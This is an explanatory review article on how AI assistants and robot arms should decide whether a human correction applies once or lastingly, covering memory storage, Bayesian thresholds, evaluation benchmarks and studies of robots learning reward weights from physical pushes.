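# When a human correction should change lasting behavior and when it should fix only the moment

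## The choice a corrected system faces

An AI writing assistant drafts a four-paragraph email, and the user cuts it to three sentences before sending it. If the user likes short emails, the assistant should make later drafts shorter. But the user may have cut this one only because the recipient was about to board a plane, and then later drafts shouldn't change. The edited text is the same either way. Anyone who designs a system that people can correct faces some version of this problem, whether the system writes text, carries cups across a kitchen or runs software tools for a user.

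A *correction* is any human act that changes what an AI system is doing or has produced, such as a push, an edit, an override, or a spoken or written objection. A correction that should affect only the task at hand is a *one-off fix*. One that should also affect later tasks is a *lasting change*, and its *scope* is the set of later situations in which it should apply. The scope might be every email the user will ever send, or only emails to one client.

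*Under-generalization* means failing to apply a correction in situations inside its scope. The user notices this quickly because they have to repeat the correction. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) describe a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network settings, then has to repeat the instruction the next day because the agent starts each session blank. *Over-generalization* means applying a correction in situations outside its scope. The extreme case is treating a one-off fix as a standing preference, but real preferences can also be applied too widely. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the assistant's memory retrieves their liking for music with a strong rhythm. This error is harder to trace because the user may not realize that an old remark led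 to the odd suggestion.

### Where a correction can be kept

The harm from misreading a correction depends partly on where the system stores it. The possible places differ a lot in how long a correction lasts there and how easily a person can undo it.

The shortest-lived place to keep a correction is the current plan or conversation. Many robot arms don't keep it even that long. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual controller yields to a person's push, then returns to its original path as soon as the person lets go. In a chat assistant, the correction stays in the text of the conversation, where the model can read it at every turn, and a new conversation starts without it. The user can therefore undo it with one more sentence or by starting a new conversation. Users can also choose this limit by opening a temporary chat, which,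 according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, can draw on existing memories but does not create or update any unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

*Memory* is text or records that an AI agent keeps between tasks and can read later, without any change to the model itself. It lasts until someone edits or deletes it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it. To remove a remark, the user has to delete both the chat and the memory, along with any copies in files or connected apps, and OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar arrangement for its assistant Claude, in which memory entries survive the deletion of the conversation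 they came from, an edit to one entry applies to every later conversation, and a full reset is permanent. Both companies also offer coarse control over scope through a separate memory for each project, which keeps a correction made in one project from affecting other work. A user can therefore undo a remembered correction easily, provided they know the entry exists.

A robot that learns from contact stores corrections as numbers called *reward weights*, which set how much each *feature*, a measurable aspect of its motion such as height above the table, counts in its objective. After a push, the robot that Losey and colleagues built adjusts these weights and replans the rest of the task, so if a person pushes it closer to one table, it also passes closer to a second. A designer can reset the weights after each task or carry them over to the next, and Losey and colleagues note that people's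 objectives change from task to task and even from day to day. The person can undo a change by pushing the other way, but cannot read the weights as they could read a sentence in a written memory.

The last place is a model's trained parameters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor stores corrections there for its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with users, turns the users' responses into reward signals, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and releases the new version if it passes its tests. The cycle takes about five hours. The signal is noisy and needs large batches before it shows any progress, so one developer's correction can't be isolated in the result. It slightly changes the model's behavior for everybody, and nobody can find and delete it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's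 *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out keeps a user's chats out of future training runs but doesn't remove the data from models Anthropic has already trained.

For personal wishes, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, argue against training a separate model for each user, because doing so for millions of users is expensive and can invalidate the results of the safety tests that the released model passed. They instead store a written description of the preference, which the user can view and change.

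### How much one edit proves

The numbers that follow are an illustration, and no study measured them. Suppose that, before any edit, the probability that this user has a lasting wish for short emails is 0.2. If the wish exists, the user shortens a given draft with probability 0.9. If it does not, the user still shortens a draft now and then, because the draft rambled or the recipient was in a hurry, and the probability is 0.2. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how strongly it predicted what happened. After one shortened draft:

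P(wish) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

One edit more than doubles the probability but still leaves it close to one half. If the user then shortens a second draft in a different setting, such as a note to a landlord after a report to a manager, the probability rises to 0.162 / 0.194, or about 0.84. If the user instead leaves the second draft long, which happens with probability 0.1 under the wish and 0.8 without it, the probability falls to 0.018 / 0.146, or about 0.12, which is lower than before the first edit. A system that records only edits misses the evidence from drafts the user sends unchanged.

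The different setting matters because the calculation treats the two edits as independent once we know whether the wish exists. Two shortened replies to the same impatient recipient on the same afternoon probably share a cause, so the second adds much less evidence than the calculation indicates.

Whether 0.53 or 0.84 is enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that the wish is lasting, *B* the cost of the repeated corrections that the user avoids if the system rightly keeps the correction, and *C* the cost of misapplication if it keeps the correction wrongly. Keeping the correction brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

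*p* > C / (B + C)

Doctors have long used the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. The two formulas are equal when C replaces H.

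If a misapplied correction does three times as much harm as a rightly kept one does good, the threshold is 0.75, and the assistant needs two edits to reach it. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and one edit is just enough. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9, and the assistant should wait for a third edit.

C depends on where the system stores the correction. A wrong entry in a memory that the user can see and delete does limited damage, but a wrong lesson in a model's parameters keeps doing damage until someone retrains the model. B grows with how many times the user would otherwise have to repeat the correction, so it is much larger for an assistant someone uses fifty times a week than for one they use twice a year.

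A user's words can reveal a lasting wish in one step, while edits reveal it slowly. If the probability of a lasting wish starts at 0.2, a single correction raises it above the 0.75 threshold when a user with that wish is more than twelve times as likely to make the correction as a user without it. "From now on, keep these short" surely meets that standard. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system that learns rules from corrections to coding agents, relies on this kind of cue. If a user who prefers concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the system keeps the stored preference; if the user writes "from now on, be more detailed", the system revises it.

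Many corrections come with no such cue, and some designers choose to have the system forget them. TellOnce creates no lasting rule when it cannot reliably determine the requested behavior or its scope. *MAESTRO* (2026), which covers conversational agents with a graphical interface, similarly instructs its booking agent to store a wish only when the user freely states it. The agent stores nothing when it has narrowed the choice to a few items and the user just picks one to proceed, or when it is in doubt. This default amounts to assuming that C is large compared with B, which seems right for someone booking a cinema seat but means many repeated corrections for a daily collaborator.

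### Keeping a correction does not fix its scope

The threshold determines whether to keep a correction, but not where to apply it. The two shortened emails, one to a manager and one to a landlord, both fit the rule "this user wants short emails". They also fit "this user wants short emails to people outside the family" and "this user wants short emails on weekdays". The probability of 0.84 is for all these rules combined, so it can't be used to choose among them.

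Gao and colleagues tested their method with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person and follows preferences hidden from the system being tested. This user had different preferences for each of four kinds of email and wanted only one kind, messages to friends about a personal problem, to be short. An assistant that correctly learned this preference from those messages but applied it to all email would also shorten the other three kinds, where the user had never asked for it.

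Vahdat and Vaezipoor list this ambiguity among the reasons corrections are hard to reuse. They note that a failure on one subject may or may not carry over to another, and that a qualifier such as "for enterprise clients" must be kept when the system turns a remark into a rule. *MindMemOS* (Huawei's MindMemOS Team, 2026), a memory system for AI agents, sorts corrections into three classes. It does not store task-temporary corrections as new lasting memories. It stores scenario-specific ones with the conditions under which they apply, and long-term ones as facts or preferences that may hold generally. A yes-or-no threshold cannot represent the scenario-specific class, which probably includes most real corrections. Each candidate scope could in principle have its own probability and threshold, but the candidates are endless, and a handful of edits does not provide enough evidence to distinguish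 them.

### Why a test has to look for both errors

If half the situations in a test fall inside a correction's scope and half fall outside, a system that never learns will score 50%, and so will a system that applies every correction everywhere. The first passes only the situations outside the scope and the second only those inside it. Neither can tell the situations apart, yet each would get full marks on a test that contained only the half it passes.

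Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench, a benchmark of 71 scenarios. Each scenario gives an agent's memory system a record of earlier work, usually with human corrections, and then tests the agent on a different subject, such as another company. An agent with no memory scored 0 on the scenarios that test recall and 10% overall. But it passed two of the three scenarios on exceptions and scored 50% on those about precision of scope, where not changing its behavior was often the right answer.

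The opposite failure also occurred. One scenario tested negative transfer, which is harm from using a lesson in a situation it doesn't fit. The agent without memory scored full marks, while three of the five memory designs that Vahdat and Vaezipoor compared scored 0. Their ranking of the designs deserves some caution because the same team wrote the benchmark, the scoring rubrics and the designs, but the memoryless agent's score does not depend on that ranking.

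One remedy is to score situations in pairs that share the same preference and request but differ in circumstances that determine whether the preference should apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) takes the rate at which a model uses the preference when it should and subtracts the rate at which it uses it when it should not, so a model that always or never uses the preference scores zero. When the eight tested models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs.

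## Pushing a robot arm: contact as evidence of what the person wants

A push on a robot arm is harder to interpret than an edited email because it comes without words, may last only a second or two, and tends to change several aspects of the movement at once. Designers traditionally treated such pushes as disturbances and did not try to interpret them.

### An arm that springs back

The usual controller, under which an arm yields to a push and then returns to its path, is *impedance control*. The engineer Neville Hogan proposed it in 1985. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. In the simplified version that Losey and colleagues ran on their robot, the motors apply

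torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper. A low K makes the arm easy to move. When a person pushes the arm off its path, the gap between the planned and actual positions grows and the arm resists a little. When the person lets go, the gap is still there, so the same formula pulls the arm back. The planned path never changes.

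Under impedance control, every push corrects the arm only while contact lasts, which often ends well before the task does. That is the right response to an accidental bump but a poor one to someone who thinks the arm is carrying a mug too high, because they have to hold the arm down until the mug reaches the table.

### From a push to a change of objective

The mug example opens *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues that introduced the approach in which a robot revises its objective in response to pushes during the task. Losey and colleagues published the extended journal version in October 2021. The argument is that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The robot chose the best path under its objective, so if the path is wrong, the objective is wrong too. The robot should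 therefore change the objective and carry the mug lower for the rest of the way.

The objective is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ is the total of one feature over all the points on a path, and each θ is the reward weight of that feature. Only the person knows the right weights, so the robot treats each push as evidence about them. An exact solution would find the best action for every possible state of uncertainty about the weights, which takes far too long for an arm that must respond within milliseconds or seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues simplified the problem by having the robot keep a single best estimate of the weights and plan as if it were correct. As a result, the robot never tries a movement just to find out what the person wants.

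During contact, the robot first works out the path that the person seems to want. A push acts at one point, but the method spreads it along the planned path while keeping the two ends fixed, so the path bends smoothly. The robot then adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one, and adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals on the corrected path − feature totals on the planned path)

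Finally, the robot replans the movement with the new weights. If the corrected path stays farther from the person than the planned path, the weight on distance from the person rises.

This rule follows from two assumptions. The first is that the probability of a person choosing a corrected path rises exponentially with the path's reward minus a penalty for its distance from the robot's own path, since more distant paths take more effort to produce. The second is that the true weights follow a bell curve centered on the starting weights, with variance α. The value of α therefore determines both the size of each step and how wrong the designer expects the starting weights to be.

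The email calculation included two possible explanations for a shortened draft, a lasting wish or a passing cause. This model has no passing causes, so it treats every push as evidence about the weights, though it allows for people pushing imprecisely. If someone nudges the arm aside to reach for a glass, the rule changes the weights of whatever features the nudge happened to alter. The same happens when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for.

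### A push that also tilts the cup

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the robot has one weight for height above the table and one for the tilt of the cup, and each feature runs from 0 to 1 at each of ten points on the path. A negative weight makes the robot avoid the feature. The height weight starts at 0, so height doesn't affect the plan. The tilt weight starts at −0.5, which is what the person wants.

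On the planned path the heights add up to 6 and the tilts to 0. The person pushes the arm down, but their hand also twists it a little, and on the corrected path the totals are 4 and 1. The differences are −2 for height and +1 for tilt. With α = 0.1, the two rules that Losey and colleagues compare give these results:

| | Height weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| After the all-at-once rule | −0.2 | −0.4 |
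| After the one-at-a-time rule | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The *all-at-once* rule applies the formula to every feature. The robot correctly learns that lower is better, but it also learns that tilt matters less than before, which the person never meant. The rule runs repeatedly during contact, so if the same difference recurred five times, the tilt weight would reach 0 and the objective would no longer penalize spilling the coffee. The person would then need more pushes to restore a weight that was right to begin with.

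Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, proposed the *one-at-a-time* rule to reduce this unintended learning. The rule updates only the feature whose total changed most, here height, on the assumption that the person wants to change only one feature at any given moment. Another feature may change most a moment later, so the person can still correct both during one task. The features must share a scale for a change of 2 in height to be comparable with a change of 1 in tilt, so the researchers normalized them.

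The one-at-a-time rule fails badly when the side effect is larger than the intended change. If the push had lowered the height total by 1 and raised the tilt total by 2, the rule would have moved the tilt weight to −0.3 and left the height weight at 0, so the robot would have learned only the mistake. The all-at-once rule would have made the same error about tilt but also moved the height weight to −0.1.

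### What the simulations and user studies found

Losey and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated people, using a point moving in a plane in place of the robot arm. One simulation measured how much the simplifications increased regret, which is the reward lost compared with the path the person wanted. When the simulated person matched the model's assumptions, normalized regret was 0.62 with the fast rule and 0.55 with a slower method that tracks a probability for each candidate weight. Both did much better than impedance control.

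Another simulation compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that only bent its path after each push. The simulated person wanted the cup to stay away from a laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop unaided. For the other robot, each correction fixed only the nearby stretch of the path, so the person had to keep making more.

The two update rules gave identical results when the simulated person pushed perfectly. Losey and colleagues then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot, because the all-at-once robot first learned to come closer and the person had to undo that.

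The first user study, from the 2017 paper, compared a learning controller with impedance control on a seven-joint arm, the Kinova JACO2. The ten participants all had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. In each task it started with one wrong weight, so it let the cup tilt, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Participants did every task twice with each controller, for a total of 120 trials of about 15 seconds each.

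People pushed with less total force and for less time when the robot learned, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one, all with p < 0.0001. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated the 120 trials as almost independent, although only ten people produced them, so these p-values probably overstate the certainty. The survey compared one score per person for each controller, and its differences were large:

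| Survey scale (7 points, higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

Participants did not find the learning robot easier to predict than impedance control. They rated their ability to anticipate its response to a correction at 4.70, against 4.90 for impedance control, which was not a significant difference. One participant remarked that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". People can feel exactly what their push does under impedance control, but they can't see a change in the learning robot's weights until the arm moves differently.

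The second study compared the two update rules with twelve participants, eleven of them from technical backgrounds. The robot's three features were path length, distance from the table and cup orientation. In one task only the table weight was wrong, and in the other both the table and cup weights were wrong. The experimenters told participants which rule the robot was using, so people may have adapted their pushes to it.

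When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule ended with weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the cup weight, which was already right, but learned the table distance significantly less well than the all-at-once rule did. One possible reason is that the table weight got no update whenever a push disturbed the cup more than the height.

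In both tasks the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But how long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the rules, and neither rule had a consistent advantage in the path the arm followed. The case for the one-at-a-time rule therefore rests mainly on the weights the robot has learned by the end of the task, which matter most if someone intends to reuse them.

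### Pushes that make sense only together

Both rules assume that each push is independent evidence about the weights. In the email example, this assumption led the assistant to count one cause twice. With a robot, it can also make a good correction look like a bad one.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag to go to a dry spot without being squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but deforms the bag. The second push moves the other arm to match and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the bag's shape is unimportant.

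The method scores the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate objective. It adds up the reward of the path after every push, giving earlier pushes less weight, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best possible total under that objective for the same number of pushes. An objective is probably the right one if the person's pushes come close to the best possible sequence for it. Finding the best sequences is slow, so the robot computes them before the task and only has to do a quick calculation during contact.

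Li and colleagues compared this method with one that treats pushes as independent and one that looks only at the final path after all the corrections. In a browser simulation with 15 participants, looking only at the final path worked about as well as reading the sequence when there was one robot. With two robots that had to keep their formation, the final-path method did much worse, because even a perfect series of pushes left flaws in the final path.

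Nine people then did the grocery task five times each with two real arms. The robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates. The sequence method was right 82% of the time (37 of 45 attempts), and the final-path method 53%. The independent method was right 31% of the time, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing, even though people were pushing deliberately and trying to be understood. The sample is small, and a robot at home would not have a list of three objectives that is certain to contain the right one.

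### When people push and when they hold back

All these methods assume that people push when the robot is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 participants, who each watched an arm place 64 colored shapes into matching holes. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of the trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. The experimenters told everyone that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a script.

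People supervising an incompetent robot withheld corrections it needed (p < 0.0001), and people supervising a competent one were more prone to give corrections it did not need (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would trust a competent robot too much and miss its errors, and would correct an incompetent one needlessly.

This is a problem for a robot that learns from every push. As the robot improves, a growing share of the pushes it receives may be unnecessary, and each unnecessary push will change weights that were already right. This also makes the movements that the person doesn't correct weaker evidence of what they want. When a user sends an email unchanged, that is some evidence that they don't want shorter emails, but someone who has watched a robot fail all morning may let a bad movement go without approving of it.

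The moment a person steps in is also evidence of what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that this timing helped a model infer the intended goal from the start of a push, when the only other clues were where the person had grasped the arm and which way they were moving it. Timing added little to the more precise estimate based on where the person let go.

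A corrected path may also be only acceptable, rather than the one the person prefers. Someone who catches the arm just before it hits a vase will push it wherever there is room, and would have chosen a different path with more time. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) therefore treats a push as evidence that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behavior was getting steadily worse just before the push. On 876 corrections from 120 people, the comparison with the replaced movement was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and the decline before the push was particularly useful for predicting when they would step in. A model that combined the two did both well, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the model to control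 a robot, so whether it would reduce the number of pushes is unknown.

Some pushes are commands. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) built a classifier that sorts a brief push into one of five meanings: move this way, keep a wider margin, slow down, stop, or go to the other target. Its average score over the five classes was 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and the team also ran it on a real arm that helped take a computer apart. A robot that recognizes "stop" does not need to find a change in weights that would explain the push. But the classification does not determine how long "slow down" should apply.

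### How long the change lasts, and where it applies

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues assume that the true weights stay constant during a task, and their robot keeps a change in weights until the current task ends. This goes well beyond impedance control, but the change does not carry over to later tasks, so the learning robot still makes one-off fixes.

That choice was deliberate. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues contrasted their aim with earlier work that used corrections to improve the robot's next attempt, and wrote that how and when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks "remains open". The journal version allows objectives to differ between tasks and days but has no rule for detecting when they change.

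The user studies can't fill this gap. The experimenters gave the robot a wrong objective at the start of every task and showed participants the path they were supposed to want. No participant had a reason to push that applied for only a moment, so a robot could not go wrong by treating every push as a wish for the whole task. The studies also didn't include a *frozen-state test*, in which the system faces new tasks and may use what it has learned but receives no further corrections. The closest measure was in the second study, which calculated the path the final weights would produce if the robot repeated the same task.

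To make changes last, a designer could start each task with the final weights from the previous one. In the illustration above, the all-at-once robot would begin the next day with a tilt weight of −0.4, whether the cup was empty or full of hot soup. A more cautious designer could carry over only part of the change, and more of it if people kept making the same correction on different days. The right fraction would depend on how often people's wishes persist, which neither study measured.

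Even when a person's wish is lasting, a push gives little evidence of how widely it applies. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from a laptop that has a cup beside it. They may want the robot to avoid the laptop, the cup or just that part of the table. All three readings produce the same movement until someone moves the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested this case with four learning models. When the models learned from movements of the arm, they all learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, although the laptop was what mattered.

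Ngui and colleagues then kept the arm's movement fixed and moved the laptop until that movement was acceptable. Only the laptop had changed, so nothing else could explain the correction, and one of the models learned something close to the right preference. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would think to correct a robot by rearranging the table.

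They also tested a conditional preference, in which the arm should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. A model with no information about the cup's state learned the same avoidance for both. The researchers gave the other models equal numbers of open-cup and closed-cup examples, with the closed-cup ones marked as showing no preference, and two of these models then came close to zero error for the closed cup. Someone who touches the arm only when it does something wrong provides no examples that show a lack of preference. The robot would have to take them from movements the person didn't correct, but the study of 60 supervisors suggests that people also leave many bad movements uncorrected.

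## Pushes the robot cannot explain

A person twists a robot's gripper to bring a tilted cup upright. The robot's objective has a feature for height above the table but none for the cup's angle. The twist also moves the cup slightly up or down, so the usual weight update adjusts the weight on height, although the person had no complaint about the height.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this failure with a robot arm. As the person corrected the cup's angle, the usual update gave false values to the weight on height, and the arm's path began to oscillate. In a separate set of single pushes from 12 people, pushes about a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the robot did have. A robot that learns from every push will therefore keep acquiring false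 preferences, which will outlast the task if the designer saves the weights.

Tracking its own uncertainty helps a robot learn from corrections, but may not be enough when it cannot explain a push. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, to track both a best estimate of the weights and the uncertainty of that estimate. After someone pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table, the robot can be confident about avoiding the laptop but unsure about the table. It can then start its next movement where a correction about the table is likely, or plan for the worst plausible weights and avoid both. In simulations, robots with the filter learned faster than one that kept only a best estimate, even when the simulated person's corrections were biased.

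But this uncertainty concerns only how much each known feature counts. If the person cares about the cup's angle and the robot has no feature for it, every candidate set of weights is wrong. Losey and O'Malley point out that the robot can calculate how uncertain it will be after a correction without knowing what the correction will be. A push about a missing feature therefore reduces the uncertainty just as much as a push about a known one.

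### Measuring how well a push fits

Bobu and colleagues let the robot consider that none of its features explains the push. Their test is whether the push was an efficient way to produce the changes the robot can measure. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If the push went mostly sideways, the person probably had something else in mind. The robot finds the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and calculates

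confidence = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the push can vary and λ is how much the model assumes people mind the effort.

In a made-up example, pushes have two dimensions (k = 2) and λ = 1. One person pushes the arm 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, which gives a squared size of 9.25. A push of 3 straight down, with a squared size of 9, would have been enough to lower the cup as far, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. Another person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways. The squared size is now 25, compared with the same 9, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. Both pushes lower the cup equally, so a robot whose only feature is height would learn the same from each under the usual update.

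To turn confidence into a learning rule, the team used recorded pushes for which they knew what each person was trying to correct. They estimated how often each confidence value occurs when the robot has the relevant feature and when it lacks it. For a new push, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the robot's features explain it. The update becomes

new weights = old weights + α × w × (feature totals on the corrected path − feature totals on the planned path)

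The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and combines that probability with how well the change in features fits each of the two cases. (Bobu and colleagues write the objective as a cost, so their formula has a minus sign.) A w of 1 gives the usual update, and a w of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. If the usual update would change the height weight by −0.2, a w of 0.1 reduces the change to −0.02.

Like the email calculation for edits, the rule for pushes allows for an explanation other than a wish the system can represent. But this other explanation is broad enough to cover an accidental bump, someone reaching for a glass, and a firm, lasting wish about the angle of the cup. The robot treats all three as one-off fixes, yielding to the push and learning almost nothing. That is right for the first two, but the third should also change how the robot holds the cup in the future.

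### Fewer false lessons

Bobu and colleagues compared the two updates in a study with 12 new participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach and did every task with both updates, without knowing how either worked.

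When the robot lacked the feature, the confidence-weighted update led to lower regret (p = 0.001), measured here as the difference in features between the arm's path and the desired one. The weights also wandered less (p = 0.0025). Neither difference was significant when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991 for regret and p = 0.16 for how far the weights wandered).

Like the 2017 study of learning from pushes, the analysis treats its trials, 192 rounds from only 12 people, as almost independent, so its p-values are too small. This makes differences look more reliable than they are, so it can't explain why regret was so similar when the robot had the feature.

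Participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence-weighted update (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot understood them (p = 0.46) or did the task (p = 0.35) any better. This is expected, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to keep the cup upright under either update rule.

### The true lessons that caution misses

The user study found no sign that learning less when unsure makes a robot miss true lessons about features it has. But the participants had just seen exactly what to correct, and other evidence suggests that the robot does miss some of these lessons.

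In the same paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate the whole movement while keeping the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, the sum of the distances to the table along the path, and by that measure the best path drops at once and stays low. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother, so the robot treated their movements as poor attempts. The one demonstration that the paper examines on its own did not clearly identify the right weights, although all 12 together did. A robot at home may get only one or two chances to learn such a preference.

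People who push clumsily are a bigger problem. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) warn in *StROL* that a robot that ignores poorly fitting pushes may learn nothing from a very imprecise person. They had 12 people teach a robot arm three tasks with each of three methods: one-at-a-time learning, the confidence-based method and their own. With the first two, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the robot with a poor objective.

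StROL is designed to infer what a person meant to teach with a clumsy push. Before anyone uses the robot, its designer supplies a set of likely preferences and a model of human error. A neural network is then trained on simulated people with these preferences and errors. It learns a term to add to the usual update, so that a wider range of pushes moves the weights towards what the person wants. In the user study, people spent less time correcting StROL than either alternative, and regret was lower (both p < 0.05).

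StROL did no better than the ordinary update when simulated people had preferences the designer had not expected. Mehta and colleagues also warn that correcting the update too strongly can prevent a person from teaching an unusual preference. StROL adjusts the weights of features the robot already has, so it cannot add a missing one.

Learning less when unsure therefore prevents false lessons but also loses some true ones, which probably most affects people who push imprecisely. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a gap in the robot's features from a mistaken model of how people act. A clumsy push about height and a precise push about the angle of the cup can both produce low confidence. No study has counted how many true lessons a cautious robot discards.

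Caution doesn't prevent every false lesson either. In another test, people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for this. It did have a feature for avoiding a laptop, and some of the demonstrated paths also kept well clear of the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. It had low confidence when the demonstrations didn't keep clear of the laptop, so more varied evidence would have exposed the mistake, but a single correction doesn't provide it.

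### Asking the person to teach the feature

A robot can also respond to low confidence by asking for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called FERL, in which the robot requests several *feature traces* when a push falls below a confidence threshold. A trace is a short movement from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

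A small neural network learns from the traces to give every arm position a value φ between 0 and 1. On each trace, earlier positions should have higher values than later ones. The model allows for imperfect movements by treating this order as probable:

P(earlier is higher) = e^φ(earlier) / (e^φ(earlier) + e^φ(later))

Training adjusts the network to make the observed orders as probable as possible. Every pair of positions on a trace is a comparison, so a trace of 39 positions, the average length in the tests, provides 741 comparisons. Training also encourages all the starting points to have similar values, and likewise all the end points. The robot then adds the new feature to its objective with a weight of zero, and updates that weight using the original push, which a merely cautious robot would have ignored.

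An expert taught six features on a real arm. The team checked the results at 10,000 arm positions, many far from the traces, and found that more traces reduced the error for most features. Twelve users, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096). Combined with an expert's pushes, the users' features also produced more accurate objectives than a network that learned from an expert's full demonstrations.

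The experimenters told users which feature to teach, but a person at home has to work that out. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Ten traces are a lot to ask for after one push, particularly if the push was clumsy and the robot already had the feature. Asking reduces the risk of losing a true lesson but takes more of the person's time.

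Some robots ask in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks at how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. Someone who is paying attention to a cup's angle keeps it nearly constant. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may not have attended to it. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and with a real arm, the robot learned more accurate objectives from these targeted requests than from random requests. It needs a list of candidate features in advance and can't ask about any others.

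The person's own words can supply a missing feature. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) passes a typed correction to a language model, which adds features, widens existing ones or removes irrelevant ones. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds the laptop as something to avoid, widens this to all electronics and drops a feature about a bowl. Twelve participants each gave the system a series of five corrections, and they rated it better at avoiding unintended consequences than a method that only adds features (p = 0.047).

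When the system widens a feature, it uses the language model's common sense to decide how broadly the correction applies. The study assigned participants conventional preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. It therefore could not show how often the system would over-generalize for someone who cares about their laptop but not their old calculator. The researchers acknowledge that common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

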